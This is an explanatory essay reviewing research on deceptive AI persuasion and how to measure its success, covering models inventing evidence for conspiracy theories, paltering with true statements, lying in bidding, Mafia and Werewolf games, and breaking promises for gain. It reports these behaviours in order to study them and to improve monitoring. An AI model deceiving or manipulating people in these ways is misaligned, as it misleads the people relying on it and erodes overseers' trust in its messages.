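| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

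In experiments 1, 2 and 4, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. In experiment 3, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. The effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory fell by about two-thirds, while the effect of arguing against one hardly changed.

The effect fell when the permitted content changed, while the rest of the prompt stayed the same, including an instruction to argue as a confident expert. That favours the claims view over the confidence view. The evidence is limited, because a model told to be accurate may also hedge more, and experiment 3 used a separate group of participants.

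Some of the drop came from conversations in which the accurate model did not follow its instructions. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory, it did not try to, and often ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, its effect was 64% of the standard model's, so using accurate claims also made its arguments less persuasive.

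A model could still mislead people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call *paltering*. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points in experiment 2 and 5.1 in experiment 3. A sender in the urn game palters if it truthfully reports that B paid on two of its last three draws but leaves out the seven draws before that, none of which paid.

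Adding falsehoods did not reliably make models more persuasive either. In experiment 4, 40.7% of Claude's claims supporting the theories were false, compared with 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini, yet Claude raised belief the most.

The number of claims doesn't easily explain the drop in experiment 3. Conversations averaged 12.6 checkable claims about the theory in experiment 2 and 12.0 in experiment 3. These averages appear to combine conversations in which the model argued for the theory with those in which it argued against it, so they could hide a larger fall when it argued for the theory. Still, they suggest that information density is only part of the explanation, and that how well the facts support the conclusion also matters.

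GPT-5.2, the fourth model in experiment 4, tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. Wording cannot explain this result, because in most of those conversations the model never made the misleading case.

The same experiment shows that people can change their beliefs without changing their choices. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After Claude or Grok promoted a theory, private belief in it rose by more than 20 points, while the share of participants willing to post in its favour rose by about 9 percentage points. The smaller rise could be due to chance for both models (*p* = .057 and .061).

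### The same false claim in 19 wordings

If claims and evidence are what persuade, rewording a fixed claim should make little difference. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, with language models as the receivers. They used templates to put each of 3,462 false statements, such as "The capital of France is London", into 19 forms. One form used "might be", another used "definitely", and others cited an authority, gave a command or imitated the way adults talk to children. The 18 receivers were open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers counted a model as persuaded only if it then accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

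The wording did matter. Averaged over the models, weakly committed statements and reports of somebody else's belief ("My brother believes...") were especially unconvincing. Formal language, commands ("Remember that...") and appeals to authority were especially persuasive.

The claims view can explain part of this result. "According to the World Factbook" adds a claim about a source, and "might be" asserts less than "is", so a sensible receiver would treat these forms differently. The view can also explain why people in the experiment by Wu and colleagues moved less towards an AI's position when it said "I'm not sure". But formal language and "Remember that" add no evidence, so the claims view cannot explain their effect. Larger models accepted the false statements less often than smaller ones, so it is uncertain how far these effects extend to the most capable models.

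### Stated odds as cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. A receiver should discount such a message when the sender would gain from misleading them. A stated probability should therefore persuade only if the receiver thinks the sender's interests overlap enough with their own, or can check the number.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models using the standard model from Crawford and Sobel. A sender sees a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action *a*. The receiver wants *a* to equal ω, while the sender wants it to equal ω + *b*, so *b* measures the conflict between them.

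If *b* is 0, the sender can state the number and the receiver can believe it. If *b* is greater than 0, a receiver who believed exact figures would give the sender a reason to inflate them. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender can at most say which of several intervals contains ω. The number of intervals falls as the conflict grows: there are at most seven at *b* = 0.01, four at 0.04 and two at 0.12.

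With *b* = 0.12, the two intervals meet at 0.26. The receiver chooses the midpoint of the interval the sender names, either 0.13 or 0.63. A sender that sees exactly 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, halfway between those midpoints, so it has no preference between the two messages. It prefers to name the lower interval for any lower ω and the upper interval for any higher ω, so it never gains by naming the wrong one. Once *b* reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible and the receiver should ignore the message.

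Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected 12,000 messages from four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the messages carried 1.8 to 4.2 times as much information as this theory allows. The models gave numbers that followed the true one closely, with a constant amount added in their own favour, rather than naming broad intervals. A receiver who knew this could subtract the exaggeration, but one who took the numbers at face value would be wrong in the direction the sender wanted.

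Almost all the information in the messages was in the stated number. A program that read the number could recover most of what the sender knew, while one that used a general numerical summary of the text recovered almost nothing. The programs were used to measure information, not as receivers a sender might fool, so the result shows where the information was but not what persuades people.

### What a receiver should believe after "B pays 70%"

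The same reasoning gives an exact answer in the urn game. Suppose that the receiver knows one urn pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, and thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. Half of all senders are honest and name the good urn. The receiver reads "B pays 70%". By Bayes' rule,

P(B is good | message) = P(message | B is good) × P(B is good) / P(message)

Suppose first that every deceiver says "B pays 70%" whatever the truth is, like a salesperson who earns a commission on B. If B is good, honest senders and deceivers all send the message, so its probability is 1. If A is good, only the deceivers send it, so its probability is 0.5. The result is

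(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

The receiver should choose B but expect it to pay about 57% of the time (2/3 × 70% + 1/3 × 30%), not 70%.

The deceivers in the original urn game are more hostile and always recommend the worse urn. If B is good, only honest senders write "B pays 70%", and if A is good, only deceivers do. The message has a probability of 0.5 in either case, so after reading it the receiver should still think B has an even chance of being the good urn.

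The answer also depends on how common honest senders are.

| Share of honest senders | Chance B is good if deceivers always name B | Chance B is good if deceivers name the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 90% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 25% |
| 0% | 50% | 0% |

The last entry cannot hold for long. If every sender recommended the worse urn, receivers would learn to choose the other one, and senders would start recommending the better urn to mislead them. In the stable outcome, receivers ignore the message.

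In this calculation, a word like "definitely" or a number like "70%" should change the receiver's belief only if honest senders and deceivers use it at different rates. A number deserves more trust than a vague recommendation only if honest senders are more likely than deceivers to give one, or if the receiver can test it.

Even a small test helps a lot. Suppose the receiver who thinks B has a two-in-three chance of being good can draw one ball from B before choosing. If the ball does not pay, the chance that B is good falls to about 46% (from odds of 2:1 to 6:7), which makes A the better choice.

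A sender can gain more influence by committing in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, which cheap talk does not allow. Cheng and You (2025) base their experiments in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* on the theory of such commitments, called *Bayesian persuasion*. Suppose B is good in only 30% of games, so a receiver with no message always picks A. A seller of B publicly commits to recommending B whenever it is good and in three-sevenths of the games when it is not. The seller then recommends B in 60% of games and is right in half of those. A receiver who knows this rule and follows the advice when the odds are even will pick B in 60% of games, even though the seller has not lied about the rule.

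In the experiments, a small Llama model was the receiver, and other models, the senders, argued for claims from debate collections. Stronger senders such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted the receiver's stance further. The senders were not bound by a public rule, so the results are weaker evidence for the theory than for the general point that choosing what to reveal can persuade without false statements.

### Whether a number helps or hurts a deceiver

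A false number can help a sender deceive because it looks like expertise. A receiver who relies on the confidence heuristic may take "B pays 70% of the time" as a sign that the sender has counted the draws. The sender runs little risk of being caught when the receiver cannot check the figure. In the political conversations, people barely noticed which persuaders relied on false claims.

Stated odds can also make a deception less likely to succeed, because a number is easier to refute. Suppose the message says B pays 70% of the time, and the receiver has drawn ten balls from B, of which three paid. If the claim were true, a result that bad would occur only about 1% of the time. "B is definitely the better urn" could still be true after those draws, since A might be even worse. The receiver would need draws from both urns to test that message.

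Evidence on human liars does not settle which effect is stronger. In one laboratory version of the ultimatum game, an allocator divided a sum of money with a receiver who did not know its exact size. Allocators who lied used proportionally more numbers than those who told the truth or deceived by omission. But lying about the size of a sum usually requires stating an amount, so the task may explain the difference. The numbers were also mainly amounts of money rather than probabilities, and one of the three groups had only seven members. At most, the result shows that numbers predicted deception in that game, not whether the deception succeeded.

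How a sender words a correct probability can also matter. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each decision had two versions, one giving the chance of a good outcome ("an 80% chance of success") and the other giving the equivalent chance of missing it ("a 20% chance of not succeeding"). The models could recommend yes, no or uncertain.

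Changing the prompt from mentioning success to mentioning failure altered the models' recommendation in 32.4% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no", and the recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. The models also rated the same action as riskier when the prompt mentioned failure, especially when the chance of success was low.

In a smaller test with three models, changing the format caused much more disagreement than asking the same question twice. Rewriting both versions into one standard format cut the rate of changed recommendations in that test from 34.2% to 6.7%.

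A deceiver could use this effect without stating a false probability. To steer the receiver away from the good urn, it could write "A fails 30% of the time" instead of "A pays 70% of the time". The error is zero either way, so a study that recorded only the presence, level and error of stated odds could miss what made the message work. But Zhang and colleagues did not test messages from a sender with its own interests, and the receiver in the urn game has to pick an urn and cannot answer "uncertain". The effect on its choice might be much smaller than 32.4%.

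This evidence counts somewhat against the claims view. The two formats assert the same thing, so a receiver who responded only to content would treat them alike.

### More deception without more contracts

If persuasion depends on the quality of the claims, telling more lies won't necessarily help. Ying, Dai and colleagues (*Evolving Deception*, 2026) studied this in a bidding game with 50 scenarios. Two models compete for a client's contract, and each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o plays the client and chooses a winner based only on the bidders' public statements. A second GPT-4o sees the private profiles and marks the false claims.

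Here *deception density* is the share of a bidder's turns that contain deceptive content. It does not measure hedges or certainty words. The table compares bidders who had explicit permission to deceive with bidders whose prompts did not mention deception. Each bidder made one bid per contract.

| Bidder | Deception density, permitted | Deception density, not mentioned | Win rate, permitted | Win rate, not mentioned |
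|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.70 | 0.52 | 12% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 4% | 4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 8% | 6% |
| Grok 4 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 10% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.54 | 6% | 4% |

Permission raised deception density for every model, but no win rate changed by more than the equivalent of two contracts in 50. The win rates were already too low to fall much, but they had plenty of room to rise and did not.

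Ying and colleagues also ran longer contests in which the bidders could question each other, and concluded that restrained deception works better than constant deception. Those results are harder to interpret because each pairing has a single win rate, which appears to belong to one of the two bidders. If both bidders were allowed to deceive, a lower win rate for one would mean a higher win rate for the other, so the figures would not show whether deception helps bidders in general.

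The results changed once the bidders could learn. After one contest, each model reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Among bidders permitted to deceive, Qwen's win rate then rose from 12% to 56%, and its deception density from 0.70 to 0.82. Other models improved too. This seems to be evidence that deception helps bidders win, and Ying and colleagues interpret it that way.

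But the rewritten instructions could have improved the whole bid, including its honest parts. Qwen's average number of deceptive claims per contest fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82, so it did not win more by telling more lies. When the researchers steered the models towards honesty during reflection, Gemini won every contest, but it still made more than five deceptive claims per contest, so this does not show that honesty wins. The result suggests that what a bidder claims, and how well the claim suits the client, matters more than how many of its turns contain a lie.

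### A precise number also sounds sure

Defenders of the confidence view can reply that giving facts and numbers is itself a way to sound confident. "B pays 71.4% of the time" makes nearly the same claim as "B pays about 70% of the time", but the first suggests careful measurement. In the quiz experiment, Claude's false answer about Darwin's ship sounded sure because of its invented details rather than any certainty words.

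The same objection applies to information density. People may weigh each claim on its merits, or they may take a long list of claims as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 data cannot separate these explanations. If the second is right, the claims persuade partly because there are many of them, regardless of their content.

A hedge changes a message's content as well as its tone. "B might pay 70% of the time" is a weaker claim than "B pays 70% of the time", and it also sounds less confident, so a receiver who discounts it could be reacting to either difference.

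The reply gives little reason to think certainty words predict success. If senders convey confidence mainly through specific facts and figures, a list containing "definitely" and "completely" will miss most of it. The reply is a stronger objection to the claims view of stated odds, because a receiver might accept "70%" without caring much about the figure. Suppose senders in the urn game wrote "B pays 60%" to some receivers and "B pays 90%" to others, in otherwise identical messages. If both versions led equally many receivers to choose B, and more than a version with no number did, the presence of a number would seem to persuade them more than its size.

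## How luck enters the measure of success

In the urn game, a test comparing the messages "B pays 60%" and "B pays 90%" would count how many receivers choose each urn. Many studies of models in games instead count who won, which depends partly on chance. That luck can hide a real link between wording and success, or make one appear where none exists.

### A draw after the choice

Suppose that confident messages lead 60% of receivers to choose B, the worse urn, and hedged messages lead 40% to do so. Each receiver then draws a ball, which fails to pay 70% of the time from B and 30% of the time from A. The loss rates are

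confident: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

hedged: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46%

The difference shrinks from 20 points in choices to 8 points in losses because the two urns' loss rates are only 0.4 apart. If a share *c* of receivers choose B, the receivers' overall loss rate is 0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*), or 0.3 + 0.4*c*, so each point of difference in choices becomes 0.4 of a point in losses. Dividing the 8 points by 0.4 recovers the original 20 but also multiplies the margin of error by 2.5, so the researcher gains no information.

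A smaller difference takes more games to detect. A study has 80% power if it would detect a real effect four times in five. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of games needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates.

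| What the researcher scores | Confident | Hedged | Games per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of B | 60% | 40% | about 95 |
| Loss, if the urns pay 70% and 30% | 54% | 46% | about 609 |
| Loss, if the urns pay 55% and 45% | 51% | 49% | about 9,800 |

The messages are equally persuasive in all three rows. The random draw after the choice doesn't depend on the wording, so it doesn't create false effects on average, but it makes real ones easy to miss. The Among Us study that found no clear relation between vague statements and winning is therefore weak evidence that vagueness has no effect on listeners.

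Poker shows how much luck can obscure a difference in skill. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds (a standard forced bet) per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

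A game can even count a successful deception as a loss. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) had language models play Mini-Mafia, a small version of Werewolf. Three players take part in the decisive discussion: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who knows neither of their roles. Each player then votes to arrest someone, and the mafioso wins if another player is arrested.

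In one published game, the detective accused the mafioso directly, and the mafioso replied by describing a dream about a red rose. The villager voted against the detective anyway. But the mafioso had voted against the villager, which left each player with one vote, and the random tie-break picked the mafioso, which had a two-in-three chance of escaping. If success is measured by wins, this game counts as a failure, although the villager voted the way the mafioso wanted.

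### A strong hand before the message

Chance can also act before the sender writes anything. A poker player, for instance, sees its cards first and may talk differently when they are good. In the invented figures below, strong and weak hands are equally common. Players speak confidently with 80% of strong hands and 30% of weak ones. They also win 80% of strong hands and 30% of weak ones, whatever they say.

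| Hand and wording | Hands | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, confident | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Strong, not confident | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Weak, confident | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Weak, not confident | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| All confident | 110 | 73 | 66% |
| All not confident | 90 | 37 | 41% |

Confident speakers win 25 percentage points more often, although their wording has no effect on whether they win. The hand a player is dealt is a confound because it affects both the wording and the result. Playing more games would not remove the confound. It would only measure the misleading difference more precisely.

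The false effect can also make confidence seem harmful. If players bluffed by speaking confidently with 80% of weak hands and 30% of strong ones, confident speakers would win 44% of the time and the others 69%.

Luck plays a similar role in Mini-Mafia, because the players speak in random order. Costa and Vicente found that mafiosos won 41.45% of games when they spoke last and 35.41% overall. If they spoke last in a third of the games, they won only about 32% of the others, so speaking last raised their win rate by about 9 percentage points. Players who speak last can answer everything said before, which probably leads them to use different words. Any wording typical of last speakers would then appear to win games, even if the advantage came entirely from their position.

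Players' names mattered a little too. Across all roles, players called Bob won 2.2 percentage points more often than players called Diana.

### Who is left to speak

In the later rounds of Werewolf, only the surviving deceivers still speak, and this selection can reverse the apparent effect of wording. The invented example below starts with 400 wolves, half of them skilled. In the first round, both skill and confident wording help wolves survive. In the second, wording makes no difference, and 80% of skilled wolves survive, compared with 40% of unskilled wolves.

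| Type of wolf | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, confident | 100 | 90 | 72 |
| Skilled, hedging | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Unskilled, confident | 100 | 60 | 24 |
| Unskilled, hedging | 100 | 20 | 8 |

In the first round, 75% of confident wolves survive, compared with 50% of hedging wolves. In the second, 64% of the remaining confident wolves survive, compared with 72% of the remaining hedging wolves. Hedging seems to help in the second round only because few unskilled wolves who hedged survived the first. Of the hedging wolves who enter the second round, 80% are skilled, compared with 60% of the confident ones.

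Survivors also contribute more text. If 50 of 100 wolves leave after one speech and the other 50 give four each, the survivors give 200 of the 250 speeches, so an average over speeches will mostly describe wolves who did well. Using only first-round messages avoids both problems, but it leaves out the rounds in which players have the most to explain.

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 games of Werewolf and rate one another's statements for deceptiveness. Average suspicion of the werewolves rose from 52% to more than 60% over the rounds, which they interpret as players getting better at recognising liars. But the averages for different rounds cover different werewolves, because some are voted out and some games end early. If votes tend to remove the most suspected werewolves, suspicion of individual werewolves may rise more than the averages suggest.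 Long games may also differ from short ones in other ways, so the comparison should follow the same werewolves from round to round.

The same problem arises when a researcher scores only the moments when something happens. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested language models on a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. Each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where that piece was.

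Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be the royal one, and it was right about one of them. This is very poor, but captures are a biased sample because, as Joshi points out, a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the hidden royal one. Scoring the probabilities on every turn avoids this bias. Joshi also notes that a model with such bad beliefs can still win, so counting wins alone would not detect them.

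### A lucky draw can clear a liar

When the same players meet repeatedly, luck in one round can affect trust in the next. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. In the urn game, an honest adviser recommends A, which pays 70% of the time, while a liar recommends B, which pays 30% of the time. A receiver who judges advisers by a single draw will therefore distrust 30% of the honest ones and trust 30% of the liars.

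A careful receiver would learn something from the draw, but not much. If half of all advisers are honest, a payout should raise the chance that this one is honest from 50% to 70%, and a loss should lower it to 30%. Even if the receiver draws five times from the urn a liar recommends, three or more draws will pay out about 16% of the time.

This luck can create a false link between wording and choice. Suppose the receiver followed a liar's advice and drew from B 1,000 times, and the draw paid out 300 times and failed 700 times. In the next round, the liar writes confidently 80% of the time after a payout and 30% after a loss, perhaps because it then has a failure to explain. The receiver follows the new advice 70% of the time after a payout and 40% after a loss, whatever the wording.

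| Wording of the new message | Rounds | Receiver follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 450 | 252 (56%) |
| Not confident | 550 | 238 (43%) |

The 13-point difference comes entirely from the previous draw. Recording choices instead of wins does not remove it, because luck has already affected the receiver's trust.

Agarwal and colleagues report a pattern that may be outcome bias. Each night in their Werewolf games, a player called the Doctor tries to protect someone from the werewolves. Other players' average suspicion of the Doctor was 62.1% when the protection failed and 54.3% when it succeeded. The Doctor has to guess whom the werewolves will attack, so a failure is at least partly bad luck.

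However, the evidence is thin, because the results cover only 39 statements by Doctors and the published counts disagree. The abstract gives 7,320 statements, but the results give 324, which at the reported average of 32.4 per game would come from ten games instead of 100. A death in the night could also make players more suspicious of everyone, not just the Doctor.

### Receivers who err without help

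A raw success rate also includes mistakes that receivers would have made without the sender's message. The solo group in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much this matters.

| Condition | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Increase over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | 29.8% | none |
| Deceptive human persuader | 62.4% | 37.6% | 7.8 points |
| Deceptive Claude | 55.1% | 44.9% | 15.1 points |

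People working alone made errors about two-thirds as often as people partnered with deceptive Claude. Claude's partners made only about a fifth more errors than the humans' partners, but after subtracting the error rate of people working alone, Claude's effect is nearly twice as large as the humans'.

The baseline can change which sender looks more effective. In the follow-up study, people facing deceptive arguments from DeepSeek v3 were 57.8% accurate, slightly better than Claude's partners. But people who took that quiz alone scored 75.3%, so DeepSeek lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, slightly more than Claude did. Comparing raw accuracy is therefore misleading, though the larger drop doesn't show that DeepSeek is the better deceiver, because the two quizzes used partly different questions.

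In the urn game, researchers can also use the baseline to tell which wording caused a difference. If half of receivers choose B with no message, a confident lie that raises the share to 60% has gained 10 points. A hedged lie that lowers it to 40% has left the sender worse off than saying nothing. If the baseline were 40%, the hedged lie would have had no effect.

Each question needs its own baseline, which is how often people get it wrong without a message. Suppose people working alone answer 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrongly, and any deceptive message adds 10 percentage points. A sender writes deceptive messages for 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and sounds confident on 20 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones. People will then answer wrongly after 52% of the confident messages and 28% of the others, even though the wording has no effect, because more of the confident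 messages are about hard questions.

### Scoring choices and expected payoffs

The simplest way to keep a random draw from affecting the measure of success is to record the receiver's choice before the draw. In the first urn example, this cuts the games needed from about 609 per group to 95. In Mini-Mafia, it would mean scoring the villager's vote instead of the arrest.

A researcher interested in harm can score each choice by its *expected payoff*, the average result over many draws. Choosing B then scores 0.7 losses and choosing A scores 0.3, whichever ball is drawn. The difference between confident and hedged messages is still 8 points, as with actual losses, but about 95 games per group are enough to detect it. This method is most useful when there are several options and some mistakes do more harm than others. The researcher needs the true probabilities, which are known in the urn game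 but usually not in an open-ended discussion.

Neither method deals with luck that comes before the choice. To deal with outcome bias, the researcher can hide the results of all draws until the last round or use a new receiver every time. New receivers are easy to arrange when they are language models without memory of earlier games. But hiding the results also prevents receivers from learning from experience, as they often can outside the laboratory.

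A researcher can control for the luck of the hand by playing each hand twice, once with a confident message and once with a hedged one, so that both kinds of message are tested on the same hands. In the poker example above, differences between hands account for about a quarter of the variance in results, and this method removes it. Luck after the message is sent still affects the results. The method also requires a game that the researcher can restart from the same point, with receivers who do not remember the first attempt.

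### Adjusting for the deal

When a game has already taken place, the researcher can adjust the result for luck instead. The method that Burch and colleagues developed, the action-informed value assessment tool (AIVAT), adds a correction for each chance event:

correction = expected value before the event − estimated value after it

A lucky event produces a negative correction and an unlucky one a positive correction. In the urn game, if a loss scores 1 and a payout scores 0, the expected score is 0.7 once the receiver has chosen B but before the draw. After a loss, the correction is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the adjusted score is 0.7. After a payout, the correction is 0.7 − 0 = +0.7, so the adjusted score is also 0.7. The draw no longer affects the score, and the result is the same as scoring the expected payoff.

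In the poker example, the average chance of winning before the deal is 55%. A strong hand raises it to 80%, so the correction is −25 points, and a weak hand lowers it to 30%, so the correction is +25 points. After these corrections, confident speakers and other speakers have the same win rate, 55%, so confidence no longer appears to affect winning.

AIVAT can also correct for a player's own random decisions if the researcher knows the probability of each one. It then averages over the private cards that the player could have held. Burch and colleagues tested these steps on a million simulated games of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

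| Method | Standard deviation per game (chips) | Games needed, compared with counting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 100% |
| Correcting for chance events only | 21.29 | 67% |
| Also averaging over private cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

Correcting only for the cards reduces the number of games needed by a third. The largest reduction requires knowing at least one player's strategy exactly. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) adds that AIVAT becomes more powerful as the researcher knows more players' strategies. Researchers don't know a human's strategy or, in practice, the full range of things a language model might say, so a study of free conversation could probably use only the weaker corrections.

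The savings matter because games between large models are expensive. *PokerSkill* (2026), a study of language models playing poker, reports that AIVAT cut the variance about thirtyfold, so 5,000 hands were as informative as roughly 150,000 unadjusted ones. At $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, each test costs $350 to $1,500 instead of $10,500 to $45,000.

Burch and colleagues prove that their corrections average to zero over all games, even if the estimated values are poor, so a bad estimate does not bias a player's average result. It can still bias a comparison of confident with hedged messages, because confident speakers hold more of the strong hands and their corrections do not average to zero. If the researcher's estimates put the two hands at 67.5% and 42.5% instead of 80% and 30%, about 13 of the 25 false points would remain. Adjusting for the hand removes the confound only as far as the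 researcher can tell a good hand from a bad one, which is much harder in Werewolf than in poker.

### Separating the players' abilities in Mini-Mafia

A sender may also win because it happened to meet a weak opponent. When Claude Opus 4.1 played the mafioso in Mini-Mafia, it won 57 of 100 games if GPT-4.1 Mini played both other roles, and 15 of 100 if Grok 3 Mini did. Costa and Vicente separate the players' contributions with a short formula for the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*:

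logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

The *logit* of *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* is 50%. *m* measures how well the mafioso deceives, *d* measures how well the detective conveys what it knows, and *v* measures how strongly the villager responds to the difference between *m* and *d*.

They derive the formula as the simplest one that meets three conditions: the result depends on *m* and *d* only through their difference, the villager votes at random if the mafioso and the detective are equally good, and the villager also votes at random if *v* is zero, however good the others are.

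For example, if the detective is better by one unit (*m* − *d* = −1), the mafioso wins 27% of the time against a villager with *v* = 1 and 12% of the time against a more sensitive villager with *v* = 2. If *v* is zero, the mafioso wins 50% of the time. A negative *v* describes a villager who tends to side with the less convincing player.

Costa and Vicente tested ten models, which gives 1,000 possible ways to fill the three roles. They ran 140 of these combinations 100 times each, for 14,000 games in all, and estimated *m*, *d* and *v* for every model. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, voting correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst at 50.6%, which is about chance, so a mafioso facing a villager like that wins about half its games whatever words it uses.

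To check the formula, they repeatedly estimated the abilities from 112 combinations and predicted the win rates in the other 28. They measured the error with the *Brier score*, here the average squared difference between predicted and actual win rates. The formula's error was 0.0073, 76.6% lower than the 0.0312 they report for always guessing 50%.

That comparison seems to be mislabelled, which makes the formula's result look weaker than it is. Given the published win counts, always guessing 50% would score about 0.052, while always guessing the mafiosos' overall win rate of 35.4% would score about 0.031. The formula therefore appears to have beaten the 35.4% guess, which is the harder of the two to beat.

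A score of 0.0073 still means a typical error of 8.5 percentage points, about as large as the 8-point effect of wording on losses in the urn game. Chance within batches of 100 games accounts for only about a quarter of the squared error. The rest comes from things the formula leaves out. The formula's errors are largest where it predicts a high chance of a mafioso victory.

In every combination, the same model played at least two of the three roles, so the formula is untested on games between three different models. The estimates of deceptive ability also depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente replaced the instructions of about 800 words with a 12-word version, the models' new deception scores correlated with the old ones at only about 0.5.

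To study wording, a researcher could add a term for it to the formula, as they do for the mafioso's name:

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*) + β × certainty-word density

A positive β would mean that when mafiosos use more certainty words, they win more often than their abilities predict. But *m* already includes whatever a model gains from its usual style, so β would reflect only the variation among that model's own messages. Luck in the speaking order and the tie-breaks would still affect the result unless the formula included the order and the researcher scored the villager's vote.

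### Counting only real opportunities

Deception cannot succeed when the rules leave the sender nothing to gain. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. They assigned nine models a public announcement in each of six games, such as how many fish they would catch from a shared lake, and told them what the other players had announced. Each model then chose its action privately. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases.

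That average mixes different situations, so Shi and colleagues sort broken promises by who benefits. A "win-win" lie helps the model without harming the group, and a selfish one helps the model at the group's expense. An altruistic lie helps the group without benefiting the model, and a sabotaging lie helps neither.

For each game, they then list every possible set of announcements and calculate the share in which each kind of lie is available. These *opportunity base rates* depend only on the rules, so calculating them requires no model.

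In one case, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has announced two fish and the others four each, so if everyone keeps their word, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the model catches one fish instead, it saves the lake and earns one fish, which makes this a win-win lie. If it catches none, it saves the lake only for the others, which makes the lie altruistic. If it catches three or more, the lake still collapses and everyone still gets nothing. No selfish lie is possible here, so not telling one doesn't show restraint.

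The *exploitation rate* is the number of lies of one kind divided by the number of cases in which that kind was possible. It averaged 72.9% for win-win lies, 38.4% for selfish lies, 27.7% for altruistic lies and 19.3% for sabotaging lies.

Adjusting for opportunity can considerably change what a model's rate of selfish lies means. In a game in which diners split the bill equally, GPT-5 told selfish lies in 50% of the three-player cases. A diner can gain by switching to the expensive dish only after announcing the cheap one, which GPT-5 did in half the cases, so it lied at every opportunity. In a game about who will volunteer for an unpleasant task, its rate was 0%, but the rules of that game make selfish lies impossible.

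The payoffs in these games involve no chance, so this method corrects for what the rules permit, not for luck in the result. It also doesn't measure whether deception succeeds, because the researchers wrote the announcements and no receiver reacted to them. The calculation requires rules that list every action and payoff, and open conversation has no such rules.

The same idea is still useful for studies of success, because a sender can mislead only receivers who would otherwise have answered correctly. In the quiz, receivers would have got about 70.2% of answers right. If deceptive messages never turned a wrong answer into a right one, Claude changed 22% of the answers it could have made wrong (15.1 of the 70.2 percentage points), and the human persuaders changed 11%. To test wording in this way, a researcher would have to know which individual answers would have been right without the message.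 Asking receivers for an answer before they read the message would show this, but committing to an answer may also make them harder to mislead.

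## What a correlation between wording and success would establish

Suppose a study records each receiver's choice before any draw, so that luck after the choice cannot blur the result. It finds that deceptive messages with certainty words work more often than those without. A reader could take this as support for any of three claims:

- *Association*: in these games, certainty words and success went together. This needs only enough games to make chance an unlikely explanation.
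- *Prediction*: certainty words help to forecast success in games that played no part in the analysis. This needs a rule fixed in advance and then tested on new games, preferably with new models.
- *Causation*: adding or removing certainty words would change whether a message works. This needs random assignment of the wording, or good reasons to reject every other explanation.

A correlation is enough for a monitor, a program that reads messages and flags the risky ones. If messages with "definitely" mislead receivers more often, the monitor can use the word without anyone knowing why, as long as the pattern holds for the models being monitored. Rewriting messages, for example by deleting "definitely" before the receiver sees it, would protect receivers only if the wording itself helps mislead them, rather than merely accompanying whatever does.

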